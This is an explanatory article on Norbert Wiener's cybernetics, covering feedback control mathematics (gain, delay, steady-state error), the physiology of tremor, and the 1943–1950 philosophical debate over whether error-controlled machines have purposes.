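# Norbert Wiener's cybernetics and feedback control of artificial agents

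## Who Norbert Wiener was and how cybernetics began

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and uses that measurement to choose the next one. A household thermostat works this way, and Wiener held that a hand reaching for a pencil does too. He developed the idea in the 1940s with engineers and physiologists, and spent much of his remaining life considering how such machines might affect the people around them.

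The idea is directly relevant to artificial agents, meaning built systems that sense their surroundings, choose actions towards a goal and act without step-by-step instruction. That description is later than Wiener, but he had something close to it in mind. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) called the fast electronic computer "an ideal central nervous system" for automatic control. Thermometers or photoelectric cells would serve as its sense organs and motors as its muscles, and gauges on the motors would measure what they had actually done and feed that information back.

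### From mathematics to physiology

Wiener was born in Columbia, Missouri. His father Leo, a scholar of Slavic languages, taught him at home for much of his childhood. He earned his first degree at 14 and a Harvard doctorate in mathematical logic at 18, then studied under Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy at Cambridge. In 1919 he joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he stayed for the rest of his career. Some of his most important early work dealt with Brownian motion, the jittery path of a particle struck by molecules, which gave him practice in applying exact mathematics to things that move unpredictably. He took the same approach in cybernetics, treating a signal as one of many possible curves and studying the statistics of the whole collection.

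In the 1930s Wiener began attending monthly dinners at Harvard Medical School, where the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth led discussions of scientific method. After each meal someone read a paper and the others criticized it. Wiener and Rosenblueth both came to believe that the best opportunities in science were in the neglected areas between established fields, and that only specialists who could understand one another's work would make progress there. Wiener remarked that ten physiologists who know no mathematics would get no further with a mathematical problem than one would.

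During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on predicting where an aircraft would be by the time an anti-aircraft shell reached it. People aimed the gun and flew the aircraft, so the mathematics needed some account of how a person carries out a deliberate movement. Wiener and Bigelow took theirs from control engineering. In their account, when someone reaches for a pencil, the nervous system continuously receives information, through the eyes or through receptors in the joints and muscles, about how far the hand still has to go, and the movement proceeds so as to reduce that distance. The person does not consciously direct each muscle in turn, and mostly could not name the muscles involved.

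If people control their movements by feedback, that control should fail in them as it does in machines. Engineers knew that a ship's steering mechanism that corrects too sharply overshoots, overcorrects the other way, and can end in wild oscillation. So Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot and oscillate when they tried to do something such as pick up a pencil. He answered at once that purpose tremor did, and that it often goes with injury to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. Wiener took this as "a most significant confirmation" of the hypothesis. It is stronger evidence than a loose analogy because he and Bigelow had described the symptom before they asked whether it existed, but a single matching symptom doesn't rule out other explanations of the tremor.

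The three men published their view in 1943. Engineers had used feedback since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the men's claim was new because it applied one analysis of purposeful behaviour to automatic machinery, organisms and intentional human action.

Wiener and Rosenblueth also tested the claim experimentally. In Mexico City in 1946, they loaded a thigh muscle in cats until a tap set off clonus, a rhythmic contraction. They then tried to calculate its frequency from measurements of how single nerve pulses travel round the circuit of nerve, muscle and spinal cord, using the methods engineers apply to oscillating control systems. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 but mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, with some reason, though the calculation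 depended on replacing the number of nerve impulses with its logarithm. He also admitted that they had worked in a hurry and that the repeat experiments of 1947 might yet refute the result.

### The Macy conferences

Rosenblueth had already presented the ideas of the 1943 paper in 1942, at a Josiah Macy Foundation meeting in New York on inhibition in the nervous system. Warren McCulloch, who studied the organization of the brain's cortex, was in the audience. In the winter of 1943–44, Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton. The computer designers and physiologists explained their methods to each other. Each group found that it could use ideas the other had developed further, but they lacked a common vocabulary.

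McCulloch then arranged with the Macy Foundation for a regular series of meetings on feedback in New York, known as the Macy conferences, which ran from 1946 to 1953. At each meeting, about twenty people spent two full days together, presenting informal papers, arguing and sharing meals. The organizers soon brought in people from outside the Princeton group, including the psychologist Kurt Lewin, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and T. C. Schneirla, an expert on how ants communicate.

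Mead and Bateson urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems. Wiener agreed that the problems were urgent and that feedback operates in societies, but he doubted that the mathematics would help much. His statistical methods needed long runs of data under roughly constant conditions, which societies do not provide. For example, steel industry figures from before the Bessemer process are little help in understanding the industry after it. He still wrote a book about society, but it was not statistical.

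### The word "cybernetics"

By 1947 the group needed a name for its subject. Every existing term favoured one of the contributing fields, so they coined "cybernetics" from the Greek *kubernetes*, "steersman". Wiener wrote that the name acknowledged the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on the governors of engines, which he regarded as the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. The English word "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. The name also referred to the steering engines of ships, which were among the earliest and best-developed feedback devices. Wiener later found that the French physicist André-Marie Ampère had used the word for political science in the early nineteenth century, and that a Polish scientist had used it in another context.

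The steersman's work illustrates cybernetics. Wind and current push the ship off course in ways he did not foresee, so he keeps comparing its heading with the intended course and adjusts the rudder to reduce the difference.

### Why control and communication share a name

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) connected control with communication by pointing out that an order is a message. An order has a different grammatical mood from a statement of fact, but it is transmitted in the same way. Control also requires a message back, because the person who gives an order has to learn whether the other party understood it and carried it out.

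An order can lose coherence in transmission but cannot gain any, so sending it does not prove that it was carried out. Wiener's example was a railway signalman, who pulls levers in his tower to set distant switches and signals. A switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm. If the signalman assumes that the equipment followed the lever, he may send one train into another. Railways therefore fit each switch and signal with a telltale, an indicator in the tower that shows its actual position, and the signalman acts on that. For the same reason, navies make subordinates repeat orders aloud.

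Wiener contrasted this with the dancing figures on a music box. Messages pass only from the clockwork to the figures, so nothing that happens to a figure can alter its dance. In a carefully designed lift, by contrast, the outer door opens because the lift has arrived, not just because it was ordered to come. Otherwise, a passenger could step into an empty shaft.

Wiener went on to say that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person. He meant that from the sender's side, both involve sending an order and getting back a sign of compliance, though he granted that the details differ. This is a good argument for studying both kinds of control with the same tools, but it does not establish that the person and the machine are alike inside.

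### The basic terms, on a thermostat

Suppose someone sets the thermostat of a house to 20 °C. That setting is the *reference*, the value or state that a controller tries to reach or hold. If the thermometer reads 17 °C, the *error* is 3 degrees. In general

error = reference − measured state.

The thermostat runs the furnace while the error is above zero and shuts it off when the error reaches zero. If someone opens a window, the temperature drops, the error grows, and the furnace comes on again. The thermostat has no information about the window and doesn't need any, because the thermometer registers the drop in temperature.

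*Feedback* is the use of an action's actual result to decide the next action. Wiener defined it as control by "actual performance rather than its expected performance". A furnace controlled by a thermometer forms a *closed loop* because the furnace warms the room, the room's temperature changes the thermometer's reading, and that reading switches the furnace on or off. A furnace on a timer that burns from six to eight every morning is an *open loop*. It burns for those two hours whatever the temperature, so it works well only if the person who set the timer predicted the weather correctly.

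The thermostat's feedback is called *negative* because it acts against the error and reduces it. *Positive feedback* enlarges a deviation. A thermostat with its wires crossed would run the furnace whenever the house was too hot, heating it further. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, observes that Wiener tended to see only the destructive side of positive feedback, whereas later physicists found that related processes can build stable and complicated patterns.

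The loop carries a *message*, which Wiener defined as any sequence of measurable events spread over time, whether electrical, mechanical or nervous. The thermometer's changing reading is one example.

*Information* measures how much a message tells its receiver, and it depends on what else the message might have been. Wiener's unit is a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, which engineers now call a bit. A message that had probability *p* of arriving carries

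−log₂ *p* bits.

A reading that had one chance in two carries 1 bit of information, and one that had one chance in eight carries 3 bits. A reading that was certain carries none, which is why, as Wiener noted, a cliché is less illuminating than a great poem. This measure also shows why a controller depends on communication. If the thermometer jams at 20 °C, its reading is certain in advance and carries no information, so even a well-built thermostat can no longer regulate the temperature. Wiener credited the statistician R. A. Fisher and Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories with reaching the idea at about the same time as he did.

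*Entropy* is a measure of disorder or uncertainty. Wiener called information the negative of entropy, in the sense that the information gained is the uncertainty removed. Before the thermometer is read, the room might be at any of many temperatures; afterwards only a narrow range is left. The term entropy comes from physics, where the second law of thermodynamics holds that entropy tends to increase in an isolated system. A warm house on a cold street is an orderly and improbable arrangement. With the furnace off, heat leaks out until the house and the street are equally cold. The thermostat and its fuel supply keep the house warm for a while, but they increase disorder elsewhere.

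Wiener thought that living things and feedback machines are local pockets in which organization can hold steady or grow while the universe as a whole runs down. He knew that some scientists doubted whether the physicist's entropy and the disorganization of a living body were exactly the same quantity. He left their objection for later and assumed in the meantime that the difference lay in the systems, not in the quantity. A thermostat works the same way whichever side is right, but Wiener's broader claims about life and society depend more on the answer.

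### The main works in order

- **1943:** "Behavior, Purpose, and Teleology", by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, is a seven-page paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science* that explains purposeful behaviour through feedback.
- **1948:** *Cybernetics* gave the field its name and its mathematics. Wiener wrote it in Mexico at the invitation of a Paris publisher, and Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, an online bibliography, lists Paris and American editions from that year. The second edition, of 1961, corrected many misprints and added chapters on learning and self-reproducing machines and on brain waves.
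- **1950:** *The Human Use of Human Beings* put the ideas before general readers without the mathematics and applied them to society. Wiener reorganized it for the second edition of 1954, which Heims found more philosophical, less political and less blunt.
- **1960:** An article in *Science*, which grew out of a talk to scientists the year before, took up the moral and technical consequences of automation.
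- **1964:** *God and Golem, Inc.*, his last book, returned to the ethical questions from the standpoint of the scientist or engineer who makes such machines.

In 1948, Wiener expected engineers to find statistical information and control theory strange, perhaps even shocking. By his 1961 preface, they used both so routinely that he worried about seeming trite, and he told cyberneticists to move on to newer problems, including machines that learn.

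## How feedback controls a machine, and how it fails

In the first chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener defines feedback as control of a machine based on its actual performance. The definition also requires the machine's moving parts to act on sensing parts, which indicate how the machine has performed.

Feedback control works in a loop. A sensor measures the current state, the controller compares the measurement with the reference, and an actuator, such as a motor, a valve or a muscle, makes a correction. The sensor then measures again, and the new measurement reflects both the correction and anything else that has affected the state in the meantime.

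### Governors and ships

James Watt's governor for the steam engine does all this mechanically. Wiener described the original version in *Cybernetics*. Two balls hang from rods on opposite sides of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage closes the valves that let steam into the cylinder. When someone connects another loom and the engine slows, the balls drop and the valves open. The height of the balls is the measurement of the engine's speed. The weight of the balls and the dimensions of the linkage determine the reference speed.

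Automatic steering uses one feedback loop inside another. The quartermaster sets a course, a gyrocompass measures the heading, and the difference between them moves the rudder to bring the ship back on course. The rudder needs its own loop because friction and the sea resist its movement. A steering engine compares the rudder's angle with the ordered angle and admits steam as long as the two differ. If friction increases, the difference lasts longer and the engine admits more steam, so the rudder still reaches roughly the ordered angle.

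With open-loop control, an engineer would calculate the load in advance and set the steam valve once, and a navigator would draw up a timetable of rudder angles before leaving port. This can work well, and there is no loop to oscillate, but the calculation has to cover everything that will happen. Wiener's example was a heavy gun, which swings easily in warm weather but moves too slowly on the same order when its grease has frozen or has sand in it. Designers therefore added a device that measures how far the gun lags behind its ordered position and uses the difference to give it an extra push. A driver similarly corrects the car whenever it swerves, and can switch from a light Austin to a heavy truck without learning separate habits.

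Wiener also mentioned a case in which people lost feedback. Telephone companies considered lines on which callers could not hear their own voices in the receiver, but rejected them because callers found them so frustrating. Callers could not tell how much of their speech was getting through, so they shouted the whole time.

Wiener worked out how much feedback reduces the effect of a weak or sticky motor. Suppose the motor multiplies whatever signal it receives by A. A gauge sends back λ times the output, and the controller subtracts this from the order X before the signal reaches the motor. Then

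output = A(X − λ × output), which gives output = AX / (1 + λA).

With an order of 1, A = 100 and λ = 0.1, the output is 100/11, or about 9.09. If frozen grease halves the motor's strength, so that A falls to 50, the output falls to 50/6, or about 8.33, a loss of only 8 per cent. Wiener warned that heavy feedback, while it steadies a machine against slow changes, generally makes it less steady against some fast ones.

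### How strong the correction should be

The simplest rule makes the correction proportional to the error:

u = K(r − y).

Here r is the reference, y is the measured state, u is the correction and K is the gain. Suppose that each correction moves the state by exactly u. If e(n) is the error at step n, the next error is

e(n+1) = e(n) − K·e(n) = (1 − K)·e(n),

so each correction removes the fraction K of the error. Starting from an error of 10, different gains give very different results.

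| Gain K | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | grows in one direction |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | shrinks steadily |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | disappears in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | overshoots but settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 | overshoots by more each time |

After n steps the error is 10(1 − K)ⁿ. It shrinks only if 1 − K is between −1 and 1, so K must be between 0 and 2.

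The row for K = −0.5 shows positive feedback, because the correction pushes the state further from the reference. Its errors are the same size as those for K = 2.5. Negative feedback with too much gain therefore does as much damage as positive feedback, but the machine swings from side to side instead of running away in one direction.

In 1868, Maxwell distinguished the same patterns in *On Governors*. A disturbance may grow or shrink, either steadily or in oscillations, and a good governor allows only the two patterns that shrink. Whether disturbances would shrink mattered in practice because England had more than 75,000 governors by then, according to the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Lecture 1*. Maxwell wrote equations of motion for small errors and reduced the question to whether every root of a certain polynomial had a negative real part. He could not fully work out the conditions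 for equations above the third degree. Edward Routh found the general test in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895.

### What delay does

The table assumes that each correction uses the latest measurement. Real signals take time to travel, and real actuators take time to move. Suppose instead that each correction relies on the measurement from one step earlier:

e(n+1) = e(n) − K·e(n−1).

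If the error is 10 for two steps running and K = 1.5, a value at which the error settled before, the errors run 10, 10, −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5, 36.25, 10, −44.4, and keep swinging wider. The trouble starts at −5, when the machine has already passed the reference but the controller is still using the old measurement of 10. It subtracts another 15, so for that step the negative feedback acts as positive feedback and increases the error.

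To find the safe range of K, look for a solution in which each step multiplies the error by the same number z. Putting e(n) = zⁿ into the rule gives

z² − z + K = 0.

The product of the two roots is K. If K is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair of equal size, so each has size √K. The error then oscillates, and its swings change by a factor of √K at each step, shrinking if K is below 1 and growing if it is above 1. If K is between 0 and 1/4, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without oscillating. So this loop is stable only if K is between 0 and 1. At K = 1 the error repeats the cycle 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 forever, and at K = 1.5 the swings grow by about 22 per cent a step.

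A single step of delay halves the safe range, and a second step lowers the limit on K to about 0.62. Wiener also calculated a limit of 1 for a pure delay, but in a different loop, where the device repeats its input after a fixed time and the length of the delay doesn't affect the limit. In the loop above, each correction adds to the earlier ones, so a longer delay lowers the limit on the gain.

Warren McCulloch wrote in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* that every such feedback loop has a natural period of oscillation, which depends on how long a signal takes to go around it. This is why Wiener and Rosenblueth could estimate the rate of clonus in their cats from measurements of single nerve pulses.

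### The error that remains

Now suppose that something pushes the machine off by the same amount d at every step, as a steady crosswind pushes a ship. Without delay, the rule becomes

e(n+1) = (1 − K)·e(n) + d.

The error stops changing when the correction K·e exactly cancels d, so it settles at

e = d/K

and not at zero. With d = 2 and K = 0.5, an error of 10 falls to 7, then 5.5, then 4.75, and levels off at 4. A proportional controller makes a correction only when there is an error, so it can resist a constant push only by leaving a constant error.

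Raising the gain K reduces the lasting error, but too high a gain makes the system unstable. Without delay, K has to stay below 2, so the lasting error is always more than d/2. With one step of delay, K has to stay below 1, so the lasting error is always more than d.

Under a heavier load, an engine with Watt's governor settles at a lower speed. The engine needs more steam, so the valves must stay wider open. That requires the governor's balls to hang lower, which happens only when the engine runs slower. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, Watt's device is strictly a "moderator" under Maxwell's distinction. A true "governor" also responds to the integral of the error, its running total over time. This total keeps changing as long as any error remains, so the correction keeps changing until the error is gone.

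A running total can also make a loop unstable. Wiener took an example from a book on control by L. A. MacColl, in which a ship's heading error sets the speed at which the rudder turns. The rudder's angle is then a running total of past errors. When the ship comes back to its course, the error is zero, but the rudder is still turned and starts to return only after the ship has swung past. Wiener showed that no choice of gain can stabilize this arrangement, even with some friction to slow the ship's turning.

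If the heading error sets the rudder's angle instead, the ship is stable at any gain, at least in a calculation that leaves out delay. Steering systems achieve this with an inner loop round the rudder, which subtracts the rudder's angle from the heading error and uses the difference to open the steam valves. The rudder then stops at an angle that matches the error. The single loop failed because it kept the rudder turning for as long as the ship was off course.

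### Tremor and ataxia

Wiener opened his chapter on feedback in *Cybernetics* with two patients who have healthy muscles but cannot organize their movements, a condition called ataxia. One watches his legs as he walks, starts each step with a kick, and falls if blindfolded. He has tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis that damages the part of the spinal cord that receives sensations from the joints, muscles and soles of the feet. In control terms, he has lost a sensor and uses his eyes as a partial replacement.

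The other patient seems well until someone offers him a cigarette. His hand swings past it, then too far back the other way, and keeps swinging. If he picks up a glass of water, he spills it all before it reaches his mouth. His sensations are intact, but his cerebellum is injured. This is the purpose tremor that Rosenblueth had named when Wiener and Bigelow asked him about overshooting. Wiener thought the cerebellum probably adjusts how strongly the muscles respond to incoming sensations, which would make the tremor a fault of gain.

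Wiener contrasted it with the tremor of Parkinson's disease, which appears mainly at rest and often fades when the patient does something. Some surgeons with the disease could still operate. He attributed this tremor to a separate loop, which he called postural feedback, that holds the joints under mild tension so that the moving muscles have something to work against. In his account, the gain of this loop is too high, but the loop for voluntary movement counteracts it, so the tremor lessens when the patient reaches for something.

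Henry Singleton built a small machine at MIT to demonstrate both faults, after Wiener had discussed the idea with the engineer J. B. Wiesner. Wiener described it as a three-wheeled cart with two photoelectric cells, one facing left and one right. The difference between their readings steered the cart either towards a light or away from it. Its makers called it the Moth when it sought light and the Bedbug when it avoided light. A second loop positioned the tiller. When the builders turned up the gain of the light-seeking loop, the cart approached the light in wider and wider swings. When they turned up the gain of the tiller loop, the steering shook when there was no light to respond to. The US Army Medical Corps photographed the Moth to help teach neurologists about tremor.

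In a 1948 magazine article, Wiener called the resemblance between such patients and certain machines "a significant parallel", and the evidence supports a claim of about that strength. The case of tabes dorsalis is the stronger one. Doctors could locate the damage on the sensory side, and patients fall when blindfolded because they can no longer use sight to make up for the lost sensation. This is good evidence that standing and walking depend on information coming back from the body.

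The explanation of purpose tremor is less certain. Singleton's cart showed that two connected loops with too much gain can produce both kinds of tremor. But its builders designed it to behave as their theory required, so its success does not show that the patients have the same fault. With a gain of 1.5, a loop settles if its signal is immediate but swings more and more widely if the signal is delayed, so a doctor watching a patient's hand swing could not tell whether the response was too strong, the signal too slow, or both.

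Cerebellar injury causes other problems besides tremor. *Physiological basis of cerebellar dysmetria*, a paper from the University of Toronto, goes back to Gordon Holmes's 1917 descriptions of people with gunshot wounds to the cerebellum. Holmes counted tremor during movement as one part of ataxia, along with misjudged distances, poor coordination between muscles, and movements that break up into separate stages. An overcorrecting loop explains the tremor well, but it is less obvious how it would make a movement break up.

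The simple model also predicts swings that grow without limit, which no arm can produce. Wiener's answer was that the swings stop growing at some fixed size if the gain falls as they build up. He suggested, only as a possibility, that some tremors work this way.

### What feedback needs

A feedback loop works only if it has a measurable result, a correct reference, an effective actuator and a signal that arrives in time. The measurement has to come from the result itself. A railway telltale connected to the signalman's lever instead of the track switch would only show him the order he had just given.

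A wrong reference is harder to notice, because the loop registers no error once it has reached the wrong state. If someone sets a thermostat to 30 °C in a house that should be at 20 °C, the furnace will heat the house to 30 °C and the error will be zero.

An actuator can be too weak. If a house loses 2 degrees an hour and the furnace can add only 1, the house cools by a degree an hour no matter how high the gain is. The actuator also needs enough different responses to deal with different disturbances, a requirement the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby called requisite variety.

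How quickly a feedback signal must arrive depends on how quickly an error does harm. Wiener noted that the loops that keep conditions inside the body steady are generally slower than those that move the limbs. Many use slow-conducting nerve fibres, and some use hormones. Even a change of half a degree Celsius in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is hardly compatible with life. But few changes in the body's internal conditions do serious harm within a fraction of a second, so a slow correction is usually fast enough.

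An inaccurate sensor can make a feedback loop fail even when every other part works perfectly. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and its thermometer reads 3 degrees too high, the furnace shuts off when the room is at 17 °C. More gain doesn't help, because the controller is already reducing the measured error to zero.

In Wiener's formula, a small error in the gauge can lower the output as much as a large loss of motor strength. In the earlier example, with A = 100 and λ = 0.1, the output was 9.09, and halving the motor's strength reduced it to 8.33. If the gauge reads 10 per cent too high, λ becomes 0.11 and the output is 100/12, which is also 8.33. Feedback makes the machine less dependent on its motor, but it still depends on its gauge. The loop cannot detect a fault in the gauge by itself, so someone has to check the gauge against another instrument.

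Irreversible actions are a problem even when the sensor is accurate. The machine with a gain of 1.5 recovered from its overshoot because it could move in both directions, but a carpenter trimming a plank cannot put wood back. If the plank is 10 mm too long and the carpenter takes off 15 mm, the next measurement will correctly show that it is 5 mm too short, but the carpenter cannot fix the error. Feedback still works if the carpenter never cuts off more than the remaining excess, which means keeping the gain K at 1 or below. If each cut relied on the measurement before last, K would have to be 1/4 or less to avoid overshooting, and the work would take longer.

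Feedback cannot correct a mistake when a single action decides the outcome. It can guide a gun's barrel until the gun fires, but it cannot change the course of an ordinary shell in flight. A miss can improve only the next shot, so the gunner has to predict where the target will be when the shell arrives.

Wiener described another way to get information before it is too late, which he called control by informative feedback. A driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel a series of small, quick turns, too slight to cause a major skid but large enough to feel whether the car is in danger of one. A driver who relied on the car's ordinary behaviour to show how slippery the road was would find out by skidding. Wiener thought engineers could build the same method into machines by adding a weak, rapid signal to the main command and measuring the response. The method works only if the machine's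 response to small, fast movements predicts its behaviour in larger, slower ones.

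## Whether feedback gives a machine a purpose

A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship corrects its course by feedback, much as a person does when reaching for a pencil. Most people would say that the person has a purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued that the torpedo has one too, and called such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

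Teleology is explanation by purposes or ends. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the philosopher Christian Wolff coined the term in 1728. By 1943 the idea had a poor reputation among scientists. Rosenblueth and his two colleagues thought this was because people had mistaken a purpose for a cause that comes after its effect, as if holding a pencil caused the arm's earlier movement toward it. They wanted to keep the concept of purpose without this backward causation.

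### How the authors classified behaviour

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow began by ignoring what is inside the object. Their "behavioristic" method looks only at output, meaning any change the object makes in its surroundings, and at how output depends on input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. The alternative, which they called functional study, examines structure, where they found deep differences between animals and machines. Animals consist largely of proteins and machines of metal. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, while machines easily reach a million. They claimed only that the broad classes of behaviour are the same in both.

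"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sorts behaviour by a series of either-or questions, the first being whether the object itself supplies the energy for its output. If it does, the behaviour is active. A thrown stone's behaviour is passive, and so is a soaring bird's, because the bird controls energy that remains outside it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed to a goal, defined as a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. The paper does not count all machines as purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its maker's purpose but does not work towards a final condition. A gun works the same way whether a hunter aims it or fires it at random. The torpedo is purposeful because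 it steers towards its target.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal change the action while it is under way, and calls only behaviour that is changed in this way teleological. A snake's strike at a frog does not qualify, because it is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Nor does a machine that someone has set to hit a bright object but that cannot detect light. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because it receives signals from its target throughout its run.

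"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is not quite consistent here. It also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, which would seem to leave the snake without a purpose. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses. A signal from the frog starts the strike, but teleological behaviour needs signals that keep adjusting the action.

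The last question is whether the behaviour involves prediction. An amoeba only follows the source that attracts it. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone as well. Shooting with a bow or a sling requires a still higher order. They thought that other mammals might be limited to the low orders, and that this might be part of what separates them from people.

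### The argument in premises

The case for purposeful machines has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Purpose can be read from behaviour directed at a goal.
2. Behaviour directed at a goal is behaviour controlled by error.
3. Error can control a machine.
4. So a machine can have a purpose.

Nobody disputes the third premise, since steering engines and governors had worked this way for decades. The weak point is the word "is" in the second. If it means only that goal-directed behaviour always involves control by error, then the torpedo's error signal does not show that the torpedo has a goal, just as the fact that all whales swim does not make every swimmer a whale. The argument works only if the reverse is true, that whatever is controlled by error has a goal.

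Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted "teleological" to behaviour controlled by the difference between an object's present state and the final state that someone interprets as its purpose. It follows that a machine controlled by this kind of feedback has a purpose, but only in this sense. The disagreement is over whether this sense captures what people mean when they say that someone has a purpose.

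People choose what to do, not which muscles to move. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. It might also explain why physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor areas, since the stimulation set off movements without setting off a purpose. But this evidence comes from people's awareness of their own aims and from inside the brain, both of which the paper's behaviouristic method had put aside, and nobody has comparable evidence about a torpedo.

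### Taylor's criticisms and the reply

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science carried a criticism by Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, a reply from Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) called the 1943 essay "highly original and provocative" but attacked its definitions. He argued that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He also objected that the essay did not define "correlation", since in ordinary usage two things are correlated if they merely stand in some mutual relationship.

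Nearly everything ends up in some relationship to something else, so reaching a final state does not by itself show that a thing has a goal. *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról* (Rózsahegyi, 1969), an essay on the cybernetic idea of an inner purpose, gives the example of a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a final position, but no one would call that position the clock's goal, because it does not help explain how the clock ran beforehand.

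Control by error is a better test of purpose than final position. If a current pushes the torpedo sideways, it turns back towards the sound, whereas the hands of the stopped clock stay wherever someone moves them. But a compass needle also swings back to north after a knock, though it has no motor or error signal. Nahas reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, in their reply, changed the classification to admit passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. The change is consistent, but it makes the category very broad, since a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl would also seem to have a purpose.

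Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes. An observer could describe the torpedo's goal as the ship, the noise or a certain spot in the ocean, and might choose the ship only because she knows what torpedoes are for. The 1943 paper had invited this objection by calling behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and had admitted that this definition was too vague to mean much in practice.

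In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything" in their paper to which Taylor did not object. They still maintained that human purposes were irrelevant to whether the machine has a purpose of its own. In one example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, a car follows a man along a road. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person drove it or mechanical sense organs and controls guided it.

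Whether anyone is driving makes very little difference to the man on the road, because he has to predict the car in the same way and jump in the same direction. A court would still want to know whether anyone was driving. So the example supports using one method to predict people and machines, which was much of what Wiener wanted, but it does not show that they have purposes in the same sense.

The problem of the observer is less serious than Taylor suggested. Someone can tow a noisemaker well behind the ship and see whether the torpedo follows the noisemaker or the ship. If it follows the noisemaker, its goal is the noise, and two observers who began with different opinions ought to agree. For some pairs of goals, people will never manage to run a test that tells them apart, but that is equally true of animals. For example, it isn't obvious whether a frog snaps at flies or at small dark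 things that move.

### Goals that do not exist

Taylor thought that the cybernetic account could not account for people looking for things that are not there or pursuing aims they never achieve. Unachieved aims are the easier case, because the definition requires only that behaviour be directed to a goal. For example, a torpedo that runs out of fuel a hundred metres short of a ship was still heading for it.

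The account has more difficulty with goals that do not exist, because it relies on signals from the goal. Rózsahegyi reports a dilemma raised by the philosopher Israel Scheffler. The final state, in which the torpedo touches the ship, lies in the future and cannot send signals now. The source of the signals must already exist, so the goal has to be the ship itself. Most of the examples in the 1950 reply fit this reading. The torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, and the goal of a mechanical dog that chases a rabbit is the rabbit. But on this reading, someone searching for an object that does not exist has no goal, which is plainly wrong.

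Rosenblueth and Wiener also accepted that one machine might seek light and another avoid it, as the Moth and the Bedbug did. Both receive signals from the same lamp, so the lamp alone cannot be the goal. Rózsahegyi concluded that the goal must be a relation between the machine and the lamp, and that the machine's internal construction determines which relation.

This suggests a way out of Scheffler's dilemma. A thermostat set to 20 °C contains that setting now, whether or not the room ever reaches 20 °C. The setting explains the thermostat's behavior, as philosophers had expected the future state to do. But an observer then has to look inside the machine, or at least infer what is in there, which the 1943 method was supposed to avoid.

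"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" deals with the problem of causes that come after their effects by defining purpose as independent of causality. Nahas finds this "very odd" and offers several readings. He thinks the likeliest is that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow assigned causes to the study of an object's inner workings and purposes to the study of its behaviour, so that the two could not conflict. If so, they gave up the main advantage of feedback here, which is that it provides an ordinary present cause for behaviour that seems to aim at the future.

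In his rejoinder, Taylor explained purposeful action by the agent's desires and beliefs, which likewise exist before the goal and can be about things that don't exist. He also pointed out that the cybernetic thesis was not new. Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a nearly identical view in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally gave his own definition of purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with what the agent expects. A reference is a little like an expectation, since both provide something to compare the world with, but it is much less clear that a number on a dial amounts to expecting anything.

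### Jonas: executing a purpose and having one

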